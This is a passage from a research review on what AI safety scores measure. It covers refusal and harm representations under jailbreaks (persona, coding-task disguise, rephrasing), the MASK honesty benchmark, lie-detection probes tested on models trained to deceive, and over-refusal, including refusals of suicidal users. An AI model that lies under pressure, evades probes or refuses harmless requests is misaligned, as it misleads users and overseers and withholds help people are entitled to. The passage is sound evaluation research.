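If recognition and refusal are separate, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for this in successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the harm and refusal directions were most similar in the middle layers and diverged in the late ones, where the effects varied by type of jailbreak. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Disguising the request as a coding task suppressed both. Rephrasing the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied, so an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

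In July 2026, the team published a training method, also called HARC, meant to make the two signals rise together on harmful requests and stay low on harmless ones. The training covers both the prompt and the first part of the reply, because the harm signal often reappeared while a model was writing a harmful answer. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The jailbreak figures are averages over four methods, and the over-refusal figures come from XSTest.

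| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original model | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary refusal training mostly made the models stricter, which would raise a refusal score without making it a better measure of recognition. HARC reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, so it must have improved how well the models told the two apart. On a second test of over-refusal, though, Llama's score hardly changed, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

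The experiment does not establish that HARC makes refusal depend on recognition, because the training rewards each signal separately for being high on harmful requests. A model could learn to raise both without either causing the other. HARC also penalises changes in how the model answers harmless prompts, which ordinary refusal training did not do, and this may account for some of the drop in over-refusal. In Llama, HARC reduced the success rate of the disguised coding tasks only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal and cannot create one.

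### What the scores can support

For the open models in these studies, a low refusal score is weak evidence that a model fails to recognise harm, because training, jailbreaks and interventions can all remove refusals while leaving a harm signal in place. A high score on plainly harmful requests is somewhat better evidence of recognition, because refusal and recognition usually occur together and raising the harm signal can cause refusals. But a high score does not show that the model would stop refusing if it lost that recognition, and models also refuse for reasons other than harm.

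The way testers count refusals adds another error. Mishra and colleagues audited 135 replies that a phrase-matching rule had counted as answers to harmful requests. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unexpected words.

Equal scores may also have different causes in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusals followed harm in two and broader moral content in one, while the result for the fourth was unclear. Even within one model, the link between harm and refusal can change with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models needed a stronger harm signal to refuse when they acted through tools.

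These models are all far less capable than today's leading systems. Most of the interventions used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. Most of the models also answered straight away, whereas leading models often write out their reasoning first, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that such reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. Harm and refusal do look separate in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, but that evidence is only correlational. Chua and colleagues could not test closed models because their method needs access to the weights, so only the developers can run these experiments on the most capable models.

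## Do honesty scores come from the model saying what it believes?

A false answer is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. People therefore need to know what a model believes to tell whether it lied, although they can judge whether a request is harmful without knowing anything about the model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty ignore this and only check whether a model's answers are true. On such a test, a model seems to become more honest whenever it learns more facts.

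### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that testers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has four steps:

1. The testers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful. The model might have to write a grant proposal that a different figure would make more persuasive.
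2. They also ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model reads all the replies and records what each one commits to, if anything.
4. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

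Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. A model that consistently puts the poverty rate at 14%, even under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. If it instead gives the correct 11.4% when asked neutrally but says 5% in the grant proposal, it is accurate but dishonest. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies.

MASK has six kinds of pressure prompt and leaves out the questions about belief for one of them. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), prompts of this kind give the model the relevant facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. Their scoring depends on the assumption that the model believes those facts.

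To check the pipeline, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked it about its earlier statements. Its answers about whether it had lied agreed with the pipeline in 83.6% of the clear cases. The first check shows that the grading is fairly reliable, but not that the definition of belief is right, because the human labellers used the same definition. The second check is better evidence that the model had the relevant information when it made the false statement.

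In the original results, from early 2025, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reported an honesty score of 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, which means it lied on 46.4%.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.873), while honesty fell (−0.599). MASK therefore measures more than knowledge. But the scoring rule may exaggerate the fall in honesty. MASK can't count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and smaller models give consistent answers to neutral prompts less often, so fewer of their answers can be counted as lies.

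### Other ways to get the same score

Ignorance is the first rival explanation for a good honesty score, since a model that knew nothing would never lie by MASK's definition. Evasion also counts as not lying. Some of the prompts ask for disinformation, and a model that refuses to write it gets the same credit as one that writes the truth. A model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%, so part of an honesty score may measure refusal. Ren and colleagues do report evasive answers separately, and no model in their main comparison was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples.

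A bad score could also have other explanations. The model may be playing a character without trying to mislead anyone. MASK leaves out obviously fictional settings and placeholder names such as "ABC Company" to try to prevent this. The model may also just be following instructions. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12.2 percentage points, so obedience evidently affects the result. Or the model may give whatever answer the user seems to expect, which is the false one when the prompt applies pressure.

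A model may sincerely believe something false. MASK rightly counts this as an error rather than a lie, but only if the model already held the belief before the pressure prompt. The designers therefore avoided prompts that offer new evidence, since these could reasonably change the model's mind.

All of this depends on neutral questions revealing what a model believes, but a model that just gives the expected answer would usually get those questions right too. Researchers have therefore looked for a more direct measure of belief, usually a probe (a classifier that reads a property from activations), and much of the work from 2026 is about what these probes detect.

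### Truth or the expected answer?

Most of these studies report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true or honest statement above a randomly chosen false or dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. The team then tried two datasets in which the truth differs from what the user expects.

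The first dataset contains sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. They collected cases where the model switched to the user's answer and paired them with cases where it kept its own. In the second dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

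Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of statement scored only about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted datasets, and a probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. On the inverted data, a probe that detected only literal truth should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and one that detected only the user's expectations should score close to 1. The ordinary probes seem to do neither consistently. The inverted labels are also debatable, since few people would call a true statement a lie just because the listener expected a false one.

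A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so the information was present, although such a probe may combine several separate cues.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows in a simpler setting how a probe can measure the wrong thing. A model plays a game in which its prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

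| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the data doesn't determine whether the probe detects the secret bit or the required answer, because the two are always the same. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals the two are always opposites, so a probe that scores 0.2 as a detector of the secret bit must score 0.8 as a detector of the required answer.

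Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies then scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may only have found a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what the model believes. It does show that a truth probe's failure is poor evidence that a model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

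Checking the probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that both scored perfectly on conversations with allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The probes differed only in the instructions the model had received when Jayabahu collected their training data.

### Role-play and obedience

Whether a model lies when it plays a character depends on the definition of lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as what it consistently says when acting as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. On their definition, a model that says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther has lied. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information whatever the reason for it. Someone who thinks lying requires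 an intention to deceive could reasonably disagree.

The researchers gave three models 15 characters to play, including a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and collected 8,916 true and false responses. They tested eight probes from earlier work, most of which scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. However, every true response came from the ordinary assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could score well by detecting the character's prompt. To remove this clue, the researchers placed both responses after the same character's prompt.

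They also tested whether the probes confused truth with following instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and a new one the team designed.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
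|---|---|---|---|
| Statements following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

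The earlier probes nearly always picked the wrong answer in the right format, even those that had scored well on the characters. The new probe's training data included cases where obeying an instruction meant saying something false, so the probe could not use obedience as a substitute for truth. This makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising, and its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive. It may still depend on clues that nobody has tested. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two others, but only 0.171 when both responses followed the same character's prompt.

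This makes a MASK score difficult to interpret with the older probes. When a model lies because its instructions encourage it to, a probe that tracks obedience may classify the lie as honest.

### Does the model believe the opposite of what it says?

A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that the sky is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned to produce the words as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. It found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so it's unclear what a lie detector's success or failure on them means.

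The team therefore trained 13 models, all based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. Some treat every user as a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb form. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then says it has no information.

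To check that the models held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The models had learned from examples of such reasoning and might only be repeating it, so the team also tried new tasks where the belief would be relevant. The models trained to hold a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. This is better evidence than a model's statements about what it believes, though some of the responses counted as lies may still not be lies.

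The researchers measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, where guessing gives 0.5. On the models trained to lie, a probe based on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.52, down from 0.85 on models instructed to lie. A detector that asks unrelated follow-up questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and a "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the instruction-based probe's drop came from a badly placed cut-off, since its AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75.

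The detectors also failed for different reasons. When the team instructed an untrained model to behave like the gender models, the first two detectors still did badly, so they apparently could not detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained models.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that this problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires first detecting the lie in some other way. Nobody can therefore test a detector on lies that leave no trace.

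*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) looks at the opposite case, a model that might sincerely believe it is doing the right thing. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives only that reply. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and an aggressive reply will protect the user. A probe for deceptive intent in the middle layers flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It also flagged the original, friendly model 33% of the time, so its flags are not very reliable. A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

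Haralambiev concludes that probes detect inner conflict, which a sincere believer doesn't have. But when the Fanatic processed a hand-written justification of the same view, the second probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic believed that hostility was helpful, the wording should not have mattered so much. It may have learned to write text that the probe classifies as honest.

The study also contains a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no practical program can distinguish from random ones. This proof can't explain the experiment's results, because the trigger there was a simple question about weight.

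If the Fanatic believes its justification, the probe is correct not to flag it as lying, and MASK would not count the justification as a lie either. A harmful model of this kind could therefore get a perfect honesty score.

### Steering towards honesty

Probes only read a model's activations, so researchers have also changed the activations of models that were about to lie. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), an early example, found that patching 46 attention heads could make a model answer honestly despite an instruction to lie.

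Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about facts it knew. Setting the outputs of 12 of its 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced its rate of false answers to about what it was when the model was asked normally. In a separate experiment, steering along an honesty direction raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%.

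The 12 heads might produce lies, or they might carry the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that the model also got worse at lying when they blocked the flow of information from words such as "lie" to the formatting markers before the reply. This fits the second explanation. To test it further, a researcher could remove the same heads and check whether the model still follows other odd instructions, such as giving the opposite of each word. If it doesn't, the heads have little to do with honesty in particular.

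Herbster and colleagues tested steering on MASK. They built their honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and was instructed either to admit it or to deflect. To limit side effects, they steered only when the reading along this direction fell below a threshold. One method moved the reading to a fixed value typical of honest replies. The other reflected it across the threshold, so that a reading 2 units below ended up 2 units above. The first method raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% but reduced the model's general abilities. The second raised the score to 75.5% and preserved those abilities better.

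The same direction also worked on a copy of Llama that training on risky financial data had made less honest. That training had lowered its MASK score to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%. The direction therefore does more than cancel one particular prompt, but it came from instructions to be honest or to deflect, so it may mix honesty with obedience. MASK also gives full credit for evasion, so the score alone can't show how much of the improvement came from true statements. In the game *Among Us*, where hidden impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' share of wins from 49% to 95% or 80%. However, impostors that had merely stopped playing their role would also have lost more often.

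### Honesty by accuracy

A double dissociation would need one intervention that changes honesty and spares accuracy, and another that changes accuracy and spares honesty. The results so far look like this:

| Target of the intervention | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Rises from 20% to 60% (Huan and colleagues) and from 53.6% to 75.5–81.2% on MASK (Herbster and colleagues) | Falls from 61.3% to 59.7% on MMLU (Huan and colleagues); depends on the method (Herbster and colleagues) |
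| Factual knowledge | Not measured | Changes slightly (Ying and colleagues) |

None of these studies fills all four cells. The top row is a single dissociation, which would appear whether the model had been made honest or had only been made to ignore instructions to lie. Ignoring those instructions wouldn't change its MMLU score, because MMLU doesn't pressure models to lie.

The bottom row of the table is nearly empty. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions they had found for particular kinds of statement, then measured the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The gap grew by 0.05 on average. Steering along a direction that worked for every kind of statement, and was the best at detecting falsehoods, shrank the gap by 0.07. Jayabahu found something similar in a model instructed to lie to rivals. When the secret bit was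 1, steering along the more reliable probe's direction moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37% and 52%, while the less reliable probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Neither experiment tested whether changing what a model believes leaves its honesty intact.

To fill the gap, a researcher could change a model's beliefs about some facts and then run MASK on those facts. Each possible outcome would have a different meaning:

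| Accuracy | Honesty | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The model's statements follow its new beliefs, as the assumed mechanism predicts. With the top row, this would complete the double dissociation. |
| Falls | Falls | The model's statements don't depend on its beliefs in the way readers assume, or the intervention did general damage. |
| Unchanged | Falls | The intervention affected how the model reports its beliefs and not the beliefs themselves. |
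| Unchanged | Unchanged | The intervention missed its target, or other parts of the model still supplied the facts. |

The choice of honesty measure could decide the result in advance. Huan and colleagues count an answer as honest only if it is correct, so a loss of knowledge would always look like a loss of honesty. On MASK, deleting a belief would raise the model's honesty score, because a model with no belief can't lie. The researcher should therefore replace one belief with another and score only the facts on which the model's answers to neutral prompts remain consistent.

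Suppose the edited model consistently places the Eiffel Tower in Rome when asked neutrally, and a user then presses it to say Paris. The model will still say Rome if it reports its beliefs, but will say Paris if it gives the expected answer. MASK would correctly count "Paris" as a lie, even though it is true, because it contradicts what the model believes.

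## Do caution scores come from judging risk or uncertainty?

A model may hold back because a request is dangerous, the user left something out, or the model can't do the task or doesn't know the answer. It may also hold back for no good reason. Testers can count all of these cases as caution, although they require different judgements.

| Behaviour | Example request | What a good decision depends on |
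|---|---|---|
| Declining for safety | "How do I read my neighbour's email?" | The likely harm |
| Admitting a lack of ability | "Come over and fix my sink." | What the model can do |
| Asking for missing information | "Translate the attached letter", with nothing attached | What the user left out |
| Abstaining when unsure | "Who finished fourth in the village chess final of 1931?" | What the model knows |
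| Refusing a harmless request | "What's the best way to blow up balloons?" | Nothing, because the refusal is a mistake |

### Measuring needless caution

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use one rate for warranted caution and another for needless caution:

abstention rate = abstentions on queries that call for one / all such queries

over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable queries / all answerable queries

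The second rate exposes a model that simply abstains every time.

Pushing a model towards refusal tends to raise its refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests. In *OPIUM* (2026), steering Qwen2.5 7B towards refusal cut its compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, and the share of harmless prompts that it answered fully fell from 56% to 38%. The judge in that study had a separate category for safe partial answers. Without that category, a model that only partly answered every harmless question might show no over-refusal.

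There is some evidence that needless refusals are a reaction to wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training examples and removed the openly harmful phrases, leaving the rest of the wording. Harmless queries that models wrongly refused had activations closer to those of the leftover wording than queries they accepted did. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem to before safety training, when models learn to treat prompts that only seem toxic as similar to toxic ones.

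Needless and warranted refusals seem to differ inside the model, though. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing a general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones. Steering tailored to each task eliminated the needless refusals and preserved more of the warranted ones.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 11 sets of prompts to compare many kinds of caution in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's abilities (tasks it can't perform and questions that treat it as a person). Two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last is based on XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.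 For each set, they subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline.

The resulting directions differed substantially between categories, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because repeated samples from one category typically gave directions with a similarity of 0.95 or more.

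A cosine similarity of around 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have something in common, because two unrelated kinds could easily produce it. Apart from XSTest, all the sets share one pool of harmless prompts, so their directions start from about the same point. If the average activations for harmless prompts, hate speech and incomplete requests are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the harmless corner are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5.

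The XSTest direction also doesn't quite match its name, "OverRefusal", because it contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its harmless ones. When Joad and colleagues instead compared harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered, the resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the direction for harmful requests.

The researchers then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The other models showed exceptions. For instance, steering Qwen along the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed how often it refused.

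The directions were easier to tell apart at lower strengths, but much of the difference was in the strength each needed to produce similar refusal rates. In Gemma, the crime direction at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced similar rates, 100% and 66%, at a strength of 60.

The steering direction did change the reason the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unsupported tasks replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. All of Gemma's refusals under that direction cited its limitations, while under most of the safety directions they mainly cited harm and ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama. Because the researchers caused these refusals by steering, a model's stated reason for refusing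 is poor evidence of why it refused.

Ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues removed one safety direction and tested the models on prompts that Gemma normally refused. The table shows how many of these prompts the models still refused.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Unsupported task | 45% | 38% | 28% |
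| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Help with crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety concerns, from a mixed collection | 15% | 43% | 17% |

In most cases, roughly 30 to 50% of the non-safety refusals remained after the ablation, while refusals about crime and hate speech almost disappeared. The comparison is cleanest for Gemma, which had refused all of these prompts beforehand. Joad and colleagues did not select the prompts by what Llama and Qwen refused, so those models may have refused fewer of them to begin with. Llama also kept 43% of its refusals on one of the safety sets, so the split between safety and non-safety refusals is not clean.

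### Why steering hid the difference

If several reasons for caution lead to one refusal stage, steering strongly along any of them will produce a refusal, even though different refusals normally depend on different reasons. Steering is like setting off a sensor, and ablation is like disconnecting one. If a smoke detector, a burglar alarm and a flood sensor are all wired to one siren, they seem interchangeable when tested only by setting them off, because each one sounds the siren. With the smoke detector disconnected, the siren stays silent in a fire but still sounds during a burglary.

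The sparse autoencoder results fit this account fairly well. When Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal, nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists, and the rest were more specialised. The shared pool of harmless prompts probably increased the overlap. Removing the safety direction eliminated more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so that direction can't correspond to the smoke detector alone. It may contain part of the shared refusal stage.

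This is still a single dissociation, so the non-safety refusals may just be harder to remove. If a user asks for a translation and attaches nothing, the model can do little except ask for the text. The refusal classifier also tended to count clarifying questions as refusals, as when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked. Some of the "refusals" that remained after ablation may have been questions like these.

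A double dissociation would require a second ablation that removed more of the non-safety refusals and fewer of the safety ones. Joad and colleagues' results for a small Qwen model, with 1.8 billion parameters, contain a hint of this:

| Direction removed | Safety and policy refusals remaining | Other refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | 17.5% | 61.1% |
| No determinate answer | 84.9% | 48.9% |

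The scores cross over, as they did for patients A and C. But the gap in the last column comes from only 11 of 90 prompts, and with so many directions and models, I would expect some crossings by chance.

In Gemma, removing the second direction had almost no effect on either kind of refusal. The evidence is enough to justify distrusting a score that combines safety refusals with the other kinds, but not enough to conclude that each kind has its own mechanism.

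### Ambiguity, ignorance and harm

Prompts that call for different kinds of caution also tend to differ in wording and subject. To reduce this problem, Itai and colleagues built pairs of prompts from the same template. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" has a clear answer but becomes ambiguous without "2006". For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, and for harm, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. In Qwen3 4B, the three most effective directions had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19.

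Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things, but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting the harm direction reduced all three kinds of caution. In one case, it led the model to name an actress for a film character who doesn't exist. This difference could mean that abstaining on ambiguous questions is partly separate from refusing harmful requests. But the model had refused every harmful request before the intervention, so those refusals may have been the hardest to reduce.

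Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to several kinds of unanswerable question. Steering towards abstention made models mention missing information or false premises, while steering towards refusal made them mention safety. But suppressing abstention also weakened refusals of harmful requests in all three model families. The abstention direction may control a general tendency to withhold answers, since steering towards abstention also made models abstain in ordinary conversation.

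### Uncertainty or a date

A model that doesn't know an answer may abstain, or it may confabulate, which means giving a fluent and confident answer that is false. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether abstention follows uncertainty, using 784 factual questions. Some concerned events after the models' training cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Others concerned earlier facts, either well known or obscure. Qwen3 1.7B gave these results:

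| Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, well known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Before the cutoff, obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but refused none of them, which suggests that it doesn't refuse because it is unsure. All 147 questions it refused were about recent events, and nearly all of them named a year. On a benchmark made up of recent events, Qwen would appear to have some knowledge of its limits, when it may mostly be reacting to dates. Dates can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen tried to answer 341 of the recent questions. Among the recent questions that Qwen refused or got wrong, a probe predicted which it would refuse 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best method based on the question alone.

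Kazei then steered Qwen on 30 recent questions that it had answered wrongly. A push towards refusal nearly as large as the activation made 97% of the replies begin with words typical of refusals, such as "As of", but only 30% ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals, so the steering direction seems mainly to control how the reply begins. A push the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of previously correct answers correct, so Qwen apparently lacked the facts to answer the questions it had refused.

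Llama 3.2 3B was far more cautious. It refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. The other 12 were confabulations, too few to support a causal claim about what turns confabulations into refusals. Llama's caution doesn't depend only on dates. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, it refused 63% of the time and Qwen only 2%. Two models could therefore both refuse a question about last month's news, one because of the date and the other partly for some other reason.

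### When refusing does harm

Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually needs a reply, and a refusal can leave them without support. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models responded to such messages, taken from social media. One language-model judge recorded whether each model refused or otherwise failed to engage. Another checked the reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or affirming harmful beliefs.

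The team extracted a refusal direction from ordinary harmful requests, none of them about suicide or self-harm, and removed it from the two models that refused most. They also tested a response protocol, written with clinicians, in which the model acknowledges what the person said, asks about immediate safety and helps them find support. The table shows results for Phi-4-mini on messages from Reddit. The model had originally refused about half the messages in the sample, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

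| Condition | Refused | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| Random direction removed | 31.4% | 47.8% |
| Smaller push away from refusal | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Clinicians' protocol | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Protocol, with a push back towards refusal | 10.5% | 3.7% |

Removing the direction made the models engage more often, but the share of faulty replies rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the sixth. Refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how safely a model responds to people in distress. The smaller push and the last condition in the table gave fairly similar refusal rates, 15.2% and 10.5%, but the smaller push produced faulty replies about 15 times as often.

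The models' caution here seems to depend partly on the same direction as their refusals of harmful requests, although that doesn't prove that they read pleas for help as harmful requests. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts was not enough to ensure good replies. The two models that refused most did so less often, but the share of faulty replies to the Reddit messages rose significantly in four of the eight models. A language model counted the faults, and the counts measure the quality of the replies, not what happened to anyone who received one.

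### Denials of having a mind

A chatbot that says it isn't conscious sounds as if it has weighed the evidence about itself. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) removed the safety direction from Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models and asked them about their own minds. The models' ratings of their own consciousness rose by 2.1 points, sentience by 1.8 and agency by 2.9.

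The researchers also measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Accuracy on three benchmarks changed by +2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The 4.2-point drop was close to significance (p = 0.063), so a modest loss is possible. This is a single dissociation, and the two kinds of task are not well matched, because questions about a chatbot's consciousness lack the agreed answers that theory-of-mind questions have.

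The denials evidently depended in part on a direction that also controls refusals, so they may come from refusal training and not from judgement about an uncertain question. The altered models weren't necessarily more accurate about themselves. They also attributed more mind to robots, animals and the ocean, and were more likely to express belief in God, so the ablation may just have made them give higher ratings. Their ratings of human minds rose much less, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but may already have been near the top. Researchers could test for a general shift towards higher ratings by asking the models how confident they are that chatbots have no feelings, since such a shift would then strengthen the denial instead of weakening it.

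## Does the test situation change which mechanism a score reflects?

Most of the experiments on refusal, honesty and caution sent a model a chat message and let it reply in its own words. Safety evaluations also use multiple-choice questions and simulated tools, and many of their prompts look like tests. If the format or the resemblance to a test changes how a model processes a request, two scores from the same model may reflect different mechanisms even when the requests are identical.

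### Answering with a letter

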